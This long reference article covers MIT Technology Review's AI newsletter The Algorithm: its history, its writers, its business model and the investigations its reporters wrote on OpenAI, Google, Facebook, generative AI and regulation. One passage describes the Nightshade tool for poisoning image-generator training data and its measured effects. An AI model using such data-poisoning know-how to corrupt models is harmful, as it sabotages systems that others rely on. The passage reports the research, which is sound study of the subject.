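# The Algorithm, MIT Technology Review's AI newsletter

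## What the newsletter is, who has written it and how it is run

MIT Technology Review publishes The Algorithm, a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence. The newsletter has existed since at least January 2018, and four of the magazine's journalists have written it: Karen Hao, Melissa Heikkilä, James O'Donnell and Will Douglas Heaven. Hao is best known for her investigations of OpenAI, Google and Facebook. Heikkilä covered generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, as it reached the public and lawmakers began trying to regulate it. O'Donnell and Heaven have written about AI's energy consumption, its military uses, and the gap between what companies promise and what the evidence supports.

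The Review dates from 1899. For most of its first century it was a magazine for MIT's alumni, and by the mid-1990s it had lost $1.6 million over seven years and might have folded. R. Bruce Journey became publisher in 1996 with a commercial brief. The entire editorial staff lost their jobs, and in 1998 the magazine relaunched as a publication about new technologies and how companies bring them to market. Steven Marcus, the former editor who had lost his job, described its new stance as "cheerleading for innovation".

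Technology Review Inc., a nonprofit company owned by MIT, has published the magazine since 2001. MIT Technology Review tells visitors at its events that it is an "independent media company" and that its authority comes from its relationship with the university. These claims are compatible as long as MIT does not interfere with the editors. Jason Pontin, who became editor in 2004, said that the job was not to promote MIT. He granted that the magazine did so indirectly, because its editors thought new technologies were generally a good thing and MIT develops them.

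### Editions, features and The Download

In each edition, a single reporter takes a subject from current AI news and explains it, or argues about it, in a conversational voice. In its entry for the Online Journalism Awards (2025), the Review gave the example of debates over how to define "artificial general intelligence", which usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

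Some editions are based on an interview. For one in May 2026, O'Donnell went back to the economist Daron Acemoglu. A few months before winning a Nobel prize in 2024, Acemoglu had published a paper predicting that AI would give US productivity only a small boost and would not eliminate the need for human work. O'Donnell asked whether two years of fast technical progress had changed his mind, and listed three things Acemoglu was now watching. O'Donnell thought the data still largely supported Acemoglu. Other editions begin with a reporter's own experiences. MIT Technology Review's *AI professors are negotiating the new realities of academic research* (2026) opens with a first-person account of a trip to a hotel in Mountain View, California.

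MIT Technology Review often publishes the text of an edition more than once. Subscribers get it first, by email. The magazine then republishes it on its website, under a note that the story originally appeared in The Algorithm and an invitation to sign up. After that, the magazine's daily newsletter may summarise it, as *The Download* (2026) did with the Acemoglu interview on 15 May. Readers who arrive from a search engine see an ordinary web article, and the note is the quickest way to tell where it came from.

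The Review publishes features, which are longer reported articles for the magazine or its website, separately from the newsletter. O'Donnell's investigation of AI's energy footprint is one example. The distinction matters for judging The Algorithm because its reporters did much of their best-known work as features and then discussed the same subjects in the newsletter.

The Download covers all of technology and goes out every weekday at 8 a.m. US Eastern time. Its writer, Rhiannon Williams, introduces the Review's latest stories in a few short paragraphs, then explains the day's technology news with a selection of links. She adds a quotation, a story from the archive and four "Nice Things". The Algorithm instead gives one reporter's account of what to make of the news.

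### The writers

The earliest dated trace of the newsletter is InboxReads' *The Algorithm* (2018), an entry that the newsletter directory added on 11 January 2018. The entry describes the newsletter as "News and views on the latest in artificial intelligence" and lists it as weekly. The Algorithm could be somewhat older than the entry.

The newsletter's author at the time is uncertain. The most likely candidate is Jackie Snow, the Review's associate editor for AI before Hao's time there. In her staff profile, *Jackie Snow*, she said she covered the present state of AI, its direction and "what's wrong with the hype around the technology", and promised to keep "Terminator" out of her stories. She did not mention a newsletter, so her authorship remains a guess.

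The record is firmer for Hao. She had trained as a mechanical engineer at MIT, worked as an application engineer at a startup that came out of Google X, and then been a reporter and data scientist at the news site Quartz. The Webby Awards, an annual prize for internet work, credit only her in their listing, *The Algorithm* (2019).

Karen Hao wrote The Algorithm alongside her other reporting for MIT Technology Review. Her staff page from the spring of 2020, *Karen Hao*, describes her as the magazine's AI reporter, with a focus on ethics and social impact, who "also" wrote the newsletter. It lists ten articles by her between 16 March and 7 April 2020, at least four of them about the coronavirus pandemic. A later MIT Technology Review profile lists her as a senior reporter with 226 posts under her name. Her regular reporting on AI helps to explain both the newsletter's access to sources and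 its overlap with the rest of the magazine.

Hao left on 30 March 2022. Talking Biz News, which covers business journalism, reported that she was by then senior AI editor and quoted her farewell on Twitter, in which she called the Review the place "where I grew up as a journalist".

Heikkilä arrived that May, according to her speaker biography for the SXSW London festival. She had been AI correspondent at Politico Europe and had earlier worked at The Economist and Helsingin Sanomat, a Finnish newspaper. It is unclear who looked after The Algorithm in the weeks between Hao's last day and Heikkilä's first.

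O'Donnell took over from Heikkilä sometime between 2023 and 2025. The Review named Heikkilä as the newsletter's writer in its entry for the Online Journalism Awards (2023) and named O'Donnell in its entry two years later. O'Donnell had studied economics at Tufts University and finished a journalism degree at the City University of New York in 2022. He came to AI as an investigative reporter who had mostly covered other subjects, including wage theft in New York's horse-racing industry and the lobbying of the trucking business. His portfolio, *Senior reporter at MIT Technology Review*, describes a recent focus on "the ways AI meets policing, war, and surveillance".

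During 2026 O'Donnell stopped being the newsletter's only writer. Heaven, the magazine's senior editor for AI, wrote "The AI industry has taken a doomer turn. What now?" for Monday 14 September. ("Doomer" is an informal, often dismissive word for someone who takes seriously the risk that AI will cause human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.) The piece appears to have been an edition of The Algorithm, though the evidence is slight. The illustration on the Japanese version, MIT Technology Review Japan's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (2026), has "AIAlgo" in its file name. As of December 2026, it is not clear whether Heaven has since taken over the newsletter or shares it with O'Donnell.

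### From a paid Friday email to a free Monday one

In December 2020, only paying subscribers could get The Algorithm. MIT Technology Review's *Newsletter Preferences* page offered it on Fridays, with the label "Subscriber Exclusive" and the slogan "Artificial intelligence, demystified". The cheapest subscription was digital only and cost $50 a year. Print and digital together cost $80, and a $100 premium tier added quarterly research reports, a website without advertisements and a discount on the magazine's events. MIT Technology Review promoted the AI newsletter with the lines "No nonsense, no jargon. Only what truly matters." On the page selling these subscriptions, it marked The Algorithm "subscriber only", a label it did not give The Download.

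Within two years the newsletter had a new day and new company. In late 2022 the Review brought out a set of five specialist newsletters, one for each working day:

| Day | Newsletter | Subject | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The Algorithm | AI | Melissa Heikkilä |
| Tuesday | China Report | Technology in China | Zeyi Yang |
| Wednesday | The Spark | Climate and energy | Casey Crownhart |
| Thursday | The Checkup | Health | Jessica Hamzelou |
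| Friday | The Technocrat | Technology policy | Tate Ryan-Mosley |

According to the Review's awards entry, all five newsletters launched in late 2022, though for The Algorithm, then nearly five years old, this was a relaunch. The magazine said it wanted the newsletters to be "conversational and chatty" and to let readers "form a relationship with our expert journalists", while drawing on the Review's reputation.

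The Review also removed the paywall, although the date is uncertain. By October 2025 it was treating its paying subscribers and the readers of The Algorithm as two separate groups, which makes sense only if people can read the newsletter without paying. It still reserves other newsletters for subscribers. In *The real story behind the biggest news in tech*, Honan offers them The Debrief, his Friday column as editor-in-chief. The Algorithm used to be a reward for subscribing and is now, presumably, one of the ways the magazine finds new subscribers.

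The stated aim has changed less than the format. The slogan in 2020 was about demystifying AI, and in 2025 the Review still praised O'Donnell for making the subject "accessible, fun, and engaging". The writer's own judgement has become more prominent. The directory listing had described the newsletter as offering news and views. By 2023 the Review was comparing its newsletters to a "smart friend who likes to keep you up to date" and claiming that its reporters often used them to break stories. Such a friend is expected to have opinions, so an edition is best read as informed commentary as well as news.

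### Readers and prizes

The size of The Algorithm's mailing list is not public. The closest figure is the "almost 400,000 subscribed readers" that the Review reported in 2023 for all five of its specialist newsletters combined. An even split would give each about 80,000, but the magazine gave no breakdown, and a person who took three of the newsletters may well have been counted three times.

The Algorithm's average open rate, the share of emails that recipients open, was 44% in 2025. The Download, the Review's general newsletter, had a rate of 38% on a list of nearly 250,000, or roughly 95,000 opened emails a day. A specialist newsletter should have a higher open rate than a general one, since its readers have asked for a single subject. Open rates are also inflated across the industry, because some mail programs load the hidden tracking image whether or not anybody reads the message. Both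 percentages come from the Review's own applications for a prize, where a publisher puts forward its best numbers.

The newsletter's best-known honour is a 2019 Webby Award nomination in the email newsletter category. The awards' listing shows no win. When Hao left the Review, Talking Biz News reported that the Webbys had named The Algorithm one of the best newsletters on the internet. *Karen Hao*, a biography from the Goethe-Institut, the German cultural institute, repeats the phrase and dates the honour to 2018. The phrase exaggerates the honour but doesn't invent it, since nominees do make a short list. "Nominated" is the accurate word.

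The Review's AI reporters have also been award finalists for work outside The Algorithm. O'Donnell was a finalist for a 2026 National Magazine Award for the energy feature. *Hype Correction*, a package of articles by the Review's AI reporters about inflated claims for the technology, was a finalist in the Online Journalism Awards.

### Money and partners

The Review's income comes partly from subscriptions and conferences. MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026), the magazine's January/February issue, carried a double-page advertisement for EmTech AI, a conference to be held on the MIT campus and online from 21 to 23 April. The Review calls it its "signature conference for AI leadership" and pitches it at researchers, innovators and "enterprise leaders", under the slogan "Where AI Moves from Pilots to Performance". The Review's events have sponsors, and the magazine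 also does custom research. In 2020 it was recruiting readers for a panel that would contribute to this research.

MIT Technology Review pays reporters to question the AI industry's promises, and it also sells the industry's customers a conference on how to profit from AI. This is common in the trade press, and it creates an obvious incentive to go easy on companies that might buy a sponsorship. That incentive doesn't prove that any sponsor has changed an edition, and a sponsor would probably not have wanted Hao's investigations of three of the largest AI developers.

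Some of the partnerships are editorial. In the autumn of 2025 the Review joined with the Financial Times to produce "The State of AI", a newsletter in which correspondents from both publications reported and commented together. Roush (2025) reported in *FT and MIT Tech Review partner on AI newsletter* that it would run every Monday from 3 November and cover subjects from the rivalry between the United States and China to AI's environmental and ethical limits. The Algorithm already came out on Mondays, and the Review made the series available to The Algorithm's readers as well as to its own subscribers. Brooke Masters, the Financial Times's US managing editor, described the partnership as combining her paper's global reporting with the Review's expertise in emerging technology.

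The Review's work also appears in international editions, including German, Chinese, Korean and Japanese. The Japanese site, which carries the logo of the publisher Kadokawa, published a translation of Heaven's September piece a day after the original. A three-point summary above the translation is credited to Claude 3, a model made by Anthropic. The article is about a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the development of such models.

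## Karen Hao's years, 2018 to 2022: OpenAI, Google, Facebook and AI colonialism

Karen Hao began reporting on AI in 2018, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, several years before most people had used a capable chatbot. She made her reputation with four investigative features, on OpenAI, Google, Facebook and what she called AI colonialism. OpenAI and Facebook invited her in, and both later regretted it or had reason to. For the Google story, a university professor gave her the draft of a paper that the company had judged unfit to publish.

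### OpenAI, February 2020

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to share its research and to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. It needed far more money to keep up with rivals such as Google's DeepMind, so in early 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns at 100 times what they invested.

Hao was a junior reporter when her editor suggested a profile of OpenAI. She told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that OpenAI was "just serious enough for a profile" but not serious enough for the senior AI reporter. She spent three days at OpenAI's office and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees, collaborators and outside experts, many of whom insisted on anonymity.

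*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) opens with an annual staff vote on when AGI will arrive. Half the lab bet that it would come within 15 years. Hao's main finding was that OpenAI's private behavior didn't match its public image. Competition and the need for money had eroded its founding commitment to openness, and she described a company "obsessed with maintaining secrecy". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) highlighted her report that employees' pay depended partly on how well they adhered to the company's charter, a 2018 statement of its mission. It also noted that Hao stopped short of dismissing that mission.

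Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and since left, agreed with her. According to The Irish Times, he tweeted that OpenAI "should be more open" and that governments should regulate every organisation developing advanced AI, "including Tesla". Others thought the piece unfair. Rao Kambhampati, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, said it had the tone of a hit piece without an actual hit.

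Kambhampati had a point about the tone. The feature exposed no fraud or dangerous experiment, and "obsessed" is a judgement. But the complaint about openness was justified even without a scandal, because OpenAI, despite its name, had begun controlling what outsiders could see. Hao's defenders also had an example of hype in OpenAI's 2019 announcement of Microsoft's investment, which described, without qualification, a computing platform that "will scale to AGI".

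Hao later told Cadwalladr that one of the first things she asked Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, on the visit was why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this problem rather than another. She had thought the question was easy, but as she recalled it six years later, Brockman paused for about 12 seconds. It was a reasonable question to ask a nonprofit, and it is odd that its leaders had no answer ready.

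After publication, OpenAI refused her further interviews. She later learned that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had emailed staff about the article. In her paraphrase, he wrote that it was bad and would affect fundraising, but that staff should get on with good work instead of starting a public fight that would draw more attention to her. Losing access worried her at first, but her mentors told her not to play "the access game", and she learned to cover the company through other sources. By the time she wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), her book about OpenAI, she had interviewed more than 250 people. She told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to the book, apart from an oblique post by Altman shortly before it came out.

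Hao's accusation has become more serious. Her 2020 feature described ideals that had eroded under pressure. By 2026 she was saying that OpenAI had created a false public narrative to gather support and capital, which implies intent. Cadwalladr brought up the board's attempt to remove Altman, when it said he was not consistently candid. That is some evidence about Altman, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was deceiving the public when Hao visited. The erosion she described in 2020 is much better supported.

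### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, December 2020

On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, announced on Twitter that the company had forced her out. She was known for research showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. The dispute was over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper she had co-written about large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Her co-author Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, gave MIT Technology Review a copy. Two days after Gebru's announcement, the magazine published Hao's account of the paper, *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

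The paper described four main risks:

- **Cost.** Training a large model takes a lot of electricity and money. Rich organisations get most of the benefit, while climate change does the most damage to marginalised communities.
- **Unexamined data.** Developers collect as much text as they can from the internet, including abuse, and end up with too much to check. Models trained on it also lag behind deliberate changes in language, such as the vocabulary of Black Lives Matter, and poorly represent people who write little online.
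- **Misdirected research.** Companies can make money from systems that manipulate language well, so researchers put less effort into systems that might understand it, or that could do well with smaller and better-chosen data.
- **Illusions of meaning.** Fluent text fools people. It can help somebody spread misinformation, and it can also go wrong by accident. In 2017 Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and police arrested him.

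Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, wrote in an email to staff, which he later put online, that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and ignored too much relevant research, particularly recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also complained that the authors had allowed Google only a day to review it. He said Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, which it would not do. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email before she got back.

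In both accounts, Gebru raised the possibility of leaving, but they differ on whether she had actually resigned. If she wanted to negotiate a date, Google chose the date for her, and "forced out" is a fair description. Simonite (2021) also used "forced out" six months later in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a long reconstruction for Wired.

Dean's criticism of the scholarship was weaker than his complaint about the deadline. The draft had 128 references and did mention work on smaller models and on measuring bias, though it argued this work had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Bender added that the conference would review the paper anyway. The conference published it in 2021.

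By 4 December more than 1,400 Google employees had signed a protest letter. When Hao interviewed Gebru later that month, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that over 2,600 employees and 4,300 other people had signed. Bender feared "a chilling effect" on AI ethics research, since many of the field's leading researchers worked for the companies they were supposed to criticise. She and Gebru were still writing together in 2026.

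#### The carbon figures

The draft's section on cost drew on *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019). They ran several language models for up to a day each, measured the power their hardware drew, and multiplied it by the training times the models' developers had reported. Their most famous figure was for a neural architecture search, an automated process that tries out many designs for a model. They assumed 274,120 hours on a machine drawing about 1.5 kilowatts, then multiplied by 1.58 to cover cooling and other overheads, for a total of 656,347 kilowatt-hours. At the average American emissions rate, that much electricity produces 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes.

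The estimate was far too high. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated it from Google's own records and got 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Strubell and colleagues had misunderstood how the search worked. They assumed full-size training throughout, but Google's researchers had tested the designs on a small substitute task and scaled up only the best. That mistake alone made the figure 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. Google's more efficient chips and data centres account for the remaining factor of nearly five.

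| Computation | Tonnes of CO₂ equivalent | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Training BERT, a Google language model, once | 0.65 | Strubell and colleagues |
| Architecture search, original estimate | 284 | Strubell and colleagues |
| The same search, corrected | 3.2 | Patterson and colleagues |
| Training OpenAI's GPT-3 once | 552 | Patterson and colleagues |

Hao could not have known this in December 2020, four months before the correction. But she also made a mistake that was avoidable at the time. Her article gave the 284-tonne figure alongside the one for BERT, and she told readers to treat both as minimums because developers train their models many times. That is reasonable for BERT but wrong for an architecture search, which developers run once for a type of problem and whose result they can reuse in many models. Google reused the result of this search in a chatbot called Meena, and Patterson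 and colleagues estimate that this saved about 15 times the emissions of the search.

Dean and most of his co-authors on the correction worked at Google, so the company was assessing its own work, and only it had the records. Strubell helped with the new paper and suggested adding figures for five large models, including GPT-3, whose training had emitted nearly twice as much as the discredited estimate for the search. Although the 2019 number was wrong, the concern that ever-larger language models would need a lot of energy was justified. Patterson and colleagues themselves wrote that Bender and Gebru had raised "several legitimate issues".

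### Facebook, March 2021

In the spring of 2020, Facebook's AI communications director, Ari Entin, asked Hao whether she would like a closer look at the company's AI work. She chose to focus on Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had spread machine learning through the company and by then ran its Responsible AI team. Over the following months she had regular video calls with him and spoke to executives and to current and former employees. She wanted to know what the team was doing about misinformation and hate speech, but Entin and Quiñonero kept bringing her back to bias, meaning algorithms that treat some groups of users worse than others.

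Hao's feature *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (2021) explains how the company ranked posts. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts a user would like, share or comment on, and the news feed gave those posts more prominence. They tested each new model on a small share of users. If engagement fell too far, they discarded it. Otherwise, they released it and kept monitoring engagement. Krishna Gade, a former engineering manager for the news feed, said his team got alerts every few days when likes or comments were down.

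This system could produce outrage without anyone at Facebook intending it, because people react more to inflammatory posts and a model trained to predict reactions will favour them. The models that caught forbidden content had to pass the same engagement test, so an effective filter could fail because it removed posts that drew engagement. Filters also needed thousands or even millions of examples of a new kind of falsehood before they could recognise it, and until then the ranking models would go on promoting it.

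Hao had several kinds of evidence for the harm. According to an internal presentation from 2016, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, Facebook's own recommendations accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. A task force set up in 2017 found a correlation between maximising engagement and political polarisation, but Facebook did not adopt most of its proposals. A former AI researcher told Hao that "study after study" had confirmed the link. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, published a chart showing that posts got more engagement the closer they came to breaking the rules. He proposed to demote such posts, using more AI to find them.

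Hao used the timing of events to explain the Responsible AI team's priorities. Quiñonero started the team in April 2018 with five people, a broad remit and little money. That August, Donald Trump accused the technology companies of bias against conservatives. Three weeks later, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since the team's creation, and AI bias became its top priority, with more staff and funding. Hao concluded that work on bias suited Facebook because it helped fend off regulation without threatening growth, while work on misinformation would have reduced engagement.

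Facebook denied this. A spokesperson said the company had built the team "because it was the right thing to do", and that several teams shared the work on ranking and misinformation. Hao checked the company's full list of initiatives and reported that none had a mandate to change the recommendation systems to limit misinformation. Her finding is strong evidence of what Facebook was doing, but weaker evidence of its motives. The team's work on bias also had an obvious use, because the US housing department was suing Facebook, alleging that its advertising algorithms discriminated by race.

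The feature's best example of the conflict between the two goals is a dispute over what "fair" meant. If 10% of one political group's posts are false and 5% of the other's are, an accurate detector will flag twice as large a share of the first group's posts. The Responsible AI team's guidelines counted that as fair. Members of the policy team under Joel Kaplan, Facebook's most senior Republican, wanted detectors to affect conservatives no more than liberals. In this example, that would mean letting through half of the first group's false posts or flagging true posts from the second. According to a former researcher, Kaplan's team once blocked a medical misinformation detector on these grounds because it had reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns.

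That account came from one anonymous source, and Kaplan's spokesperson would not comment on it on the record. The spokesperson said that similar cases reported in other newspapers were isolated and mischaracterised. The Review also corrected a line suggesting that Kaplan had used Fairness Flow, the team's tool for measuring bias. He had not, although members of his team had asked for changes to models that contradicted the guidelines.

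In their last conversation, a month after the riot at the US Capitol, Quiñonero argued that AI often got the blame unfairly, since people would spread lies on Facebook with or without it. This is true, but it doesn't answer the charge that Facebook's recommendations spread the lies further. When Hao asked whether he really believed that algorithms had had no effect on the problem, he said, "Honest to God, I don't know."

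A copy of the article is among the documents for a House of Representatives hearing held on 25 March 2021, two weeks after publication. The host of an Earwolf podcast (2021) called it close to a "smoking gun" and said that a team trying to fight misinformation had been steered away from doing so. This overstates what Hao found. Some early members had proposed ways to reduce polarisation, but the team had never made misinformation its main focus.

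In November, Hao (2021) reported in *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* that the two companies were paying millions of dollars to the operators of clickbait pages. The story opens in Myanmar, a month after the fall of its democratic government. Facebook had admitted in 2018 that it had done too little to stop people using its platform to incite violence there. If the company was also paying people to produce the material, better filters and ranking would solve only part of the problem. The story also went into the House record for a hearing on 1 December.

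### AI colonialism, April 2022

Hao's last big project for MIT Technology Review, a series on AI colonialism, came out three weeks after she left. The MIT Knight Science Journalism Fellowship Program and the Pulitzer Center supported it. Its introduction, *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), argues that AI enriches a powerful few at the expense of communities that earlier empires dispossessed. The idea draws on *The Costs of Connection*, a book that proposed the term "data colonialism".

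Hao compared what the AI industry takes with what European empires took. The industry takes data in place of land and natural resources, and it uses cheap, insecure labour, often in poorer countries. In both cases, she argued, the people who supply these things have little say and see little of the profit. Companies do not conquer territory or run on mass slavery, and Hao did not claim that the industry was repeating the empires' violence. She said that such a claim would diminish past suffering.

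The comparison with colonialism works best for Venezuela. Data-labelling firms, which hire people to tag the images and text that AI systems learn from, found desperate workers there during an economic collapse. The firms paid them little, and the labelled data went to a foreign industry. But the firms did not cause the collapse, and workers with no better offer may still have been glad of the work. People have the same argument about exploitation in clothing factories, and it can be settled either way without mentioning empire.

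According to the series, AI surveillance tools in South Africa, built from data on people's faces and behaviour, were entrenching racial hierarchies and fuelling a "digital apartheid". The historical connection is strong, because the inequality dates from colonial rule and apartheid. But a government ran apartheid inside its own country, and a local company could do the same damage with the same cameras. To call this colonialism in Hao's sense, one would also need to show that wealth or data was flowing to somebody more powerful elsewhere.

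Indonesia fits the colonial framing least well. The series followed ride-hailing drivers there who were building communities to resist an algorithm's control. Drivers in London and New York have similar complaints about their apps, so the conflict is mainly between workers and a company that manages them by software. Indonesia's colonial past may affect how poor the drivers are and what choices they have, but it doesn't explain the algorithm.

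Hao's New Zealand story, *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people*, describes a remedy. It covers Te Hiku Media, a project led by an Indigenous couple to revive the Māori language with AI while the community keeps control of its own data. Literal colonisation helped push the language into decline, so the fear that outsiders will now take the recordings too is easy to understand. The case also shows that Hao objected to who owned the technology rather than to the technology itself.

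Some scholars use a broader definition that would cover all four cases. *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, an academic paper about machine learning, treats colonisation as "historical and ongoing", a set of power relations that outlived the empires. On that view, it matters less who owns the Indonesian app or the South African cameras. But so wide a definition makes it hard to say which unequal relationships between rich and poor are not colonial. "Extraction" would have been a less memorable word but a more exact one for most of what the series reported.

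Hao kept the metaphor and built her book around it. The Oman Observer's *Karen explores AI's role in modern imperialism* (2025) reported that she had not made the comparison lightly. In 2026 she extended it, telling Cadwalladr that empires depend on the resources they claim, so people can weaken them by refusing to supply those resources. Her evidence included protests that had stalled more than $100 billion of American data-centre projects in 2025. She also credited "grassroots action" for OpenAI's decision to close Sora, its video generator, which she attributed to a shortage of computing power, nervous investors and flat usage. The protests may well have contributed to the first two. Flat usage is weaker evidence of grassroots action, because people often stop using an app out of boredom.

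## Melissa Heikkilä's years, 2022 to 2024: generative AI, regulation and the extinction debate

Melissa Heikkilä's subject changed a few months after she joined the Review. In August 2022 the startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, and on 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hao had needed insiders, leaked drafts or an invitation to find out what a company's AI was doing, but Heikkilä and her readers could often just try the product.

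### The Lensa test

Prisma Labs' app Lensa turned selfies into stylised portraits, which spread across social media in December 2022. Heikkilä's colleagues got flattering portraits as astronauts and warriors. She described her own results in an MIT Technology Review feature, *The Viral AI avatar App Lensa Undressed Me* (2022), and again the next day in The Algorithm.

In the 13 December edition (MIT Technology Review, 2022), Heikkilä reported that 16 of the 100 avatars she generated were topless and another 14 showed her in skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. Many looked nothing like her and resembled generic Asian women from anime or video games. When she told the app she was male, the avatars were clothed, looked assertive and had a face she recognised.

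Lensa ran on Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION-5B, an enormous collection of images scraped from the internet. Such a model learns which images tend to go with which words, so if a large share of the web's pictures of Asian women are pornographic, it will tend to produce pornographic images of them. But the training data are only part of the explanation. Ryan Steed, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University who had studied bias in image generators, told Heikkilä that people also choose the data and decide whether to correct for their biases. Her experience with the male setting supports his point. She thought the app was probably using different prompts for men, which would have been Prisma's choice.

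Prisma Labs said that all genders experienced "sporadic sexualization". Thirty images in 100 is more than "sporadic" suggests, but the figure comes from one woman using one app, and Heikkilä gave no matching count for her colleagues. It doesn't show how often Lensa sexualized women in general. The comparison between the two settings is better evidence, because the face stayed the same and only the stated gender changed.

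In December 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B, the data set she had been suspicious of, contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The organisation behind the data set took it offline.

### Artists and private people in the training data

Scraping also collected the work of living artists. In a September 2022 feature, Heikkilä wrote about Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy landscapes whose name had become popular in prompts for image generators. Stable Diffusion users had put his name in about 93,000 prompts, compared with roughly 2,000 for Picasso's. Rutkowski had not agreed to this, and he worried that searches for his name would soon turn up mostly pictures he hadn't made.

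A year later she reported on a possible defence, again in a feature. Nightshade, a tool from Ben Zhao's team at the University of Chicago, changes images in ways that people can't see but that mislead models trained on them. An artist might alter a picture of a dog so that a model learns from it as though it showed a cat. When the team trained Stable Diffusion on 50 such images, it drew dogs with too many limbs, and with 300 it drew cats when asked for dogs. The damage also spread to related words such as "puppy" and "wolf".

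Zhao wanted to make scraping risky enough that companies would ask artists for permission. But Heikkilä reported that the largest models train on billions of images, so an attack on them would need thousands of poisoned samples. In 2025 another group of researchers demonstrated LightShed, a tool that detects and removes Nightshade's changes. Nightshade may still raise the cost of using art without permission, but artists can't rely on it to prevent copying.

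Heikkilä had looked at the risk to private people in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, in a feature called "What does GPT-3 'know' about me?" She questioned GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, about herself and Mat Honan, her editor-in-chief. Its answers correctly stated that Honan lived in San Francisco with a wife and two daughters but got their names wrong. They also included a false phone number and a false credit card number.

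Her test showed that a model can repeat true personal details that someone posted for a different audience, and can also invent false ones that sound just as authoritative. Invented details can be worse for the person. Heikkilä's example was Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, whom Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 had called a terrorist. Deleting a web page would not help Schaake, because the accusation did not appear on any page.

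### The EU AI Act

Heikkilä had followed the EU's AI Act since her time at Politico. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023. Her MIT Technology Review feature on the deal, *Five things you need to know about the EU's new AI Act*, explained that the law regulates AI mainly by how people use it, with stricter rules for uses that pose a greater threat to people's rights or safety. Spam filters and most other everyday uses get what she called "a free pass".

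ChatGPT had complicated this scheme because a large language model has no single use, so lawmakers had to decide what to require of the model itself. They settled on documentation, compliance with copyright law and some disclosure of the training data, with further duties for the most powerful models. Companies make the first assessment of whether a model falls into that group, based on the amount of computing used to train it.

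Three years later, only some of the law applies:

| What the Act covers | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses with "unacceptable" risk | A ban | In force since February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Documentation, copyright compliance, disclosure about training data | In force since August 2025 |
| Chatbots and deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | In force since August 2026, with extra time for some existing generators |
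| High-risk uses, such as in education or border control | Risk controls, good data, human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Most other uses | None | Not applicable |

Heikkilä expected the Act, as a binding law, to change how companies behaved. She wrote that they loved to talk about ethics, but cut their responsible-AI teams early in a round of layoffs and could rewrite their policies whenever they liked. The Act's duties for high-risk uses, which were the centre of the original proposal, do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm DLA Piper, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus replaced that timetable. The new dates, according to the legal news site Lexgo, are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in other products. Systems already on the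 market by then are exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

Her second prediction, that AI companies would still have "a lot of wiggle room", has proved more accurate. Companies now have more time as well as the discretion she described. PayTechLaw's *Simplification before application* calls the delay "a significant reprieve", but notes that companies still lack the standards and guidance they need to comply. That is a fair reason to postpone the rules, though it doesn't help people whom automated systems turn down for jobs in the meantime.

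The amendments did tighten the law in one respect. DLA Piper lists a new ban on certain harmful generative AI practices, aimed mainly at software that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Heikkilä had warned about that kind of tool in her 2022 edition on Lensa.

### Checking the White House commitments

The United States relied on voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight of them to the White House. Among other things, they agreed to have testers attack their models before release (red-teaming) and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

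For a feature in July 2024, Heikkilä asked the companies what they had done. She found progress on red-teaming and on watermarks, hidden signals that identify a picture or text as AI-made, but much less on transparency and accountability. Nobody outside the companies, including Heikkilä, had the power to check their answers. Companies are likely to choose the best parts of their record when they describe it themselves, so her mixed verdict may be too generous.

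Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety practices, independently reviewed the commitments after a year and reached a similar conclusion. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* summed up the companies' adherence as "patchy".

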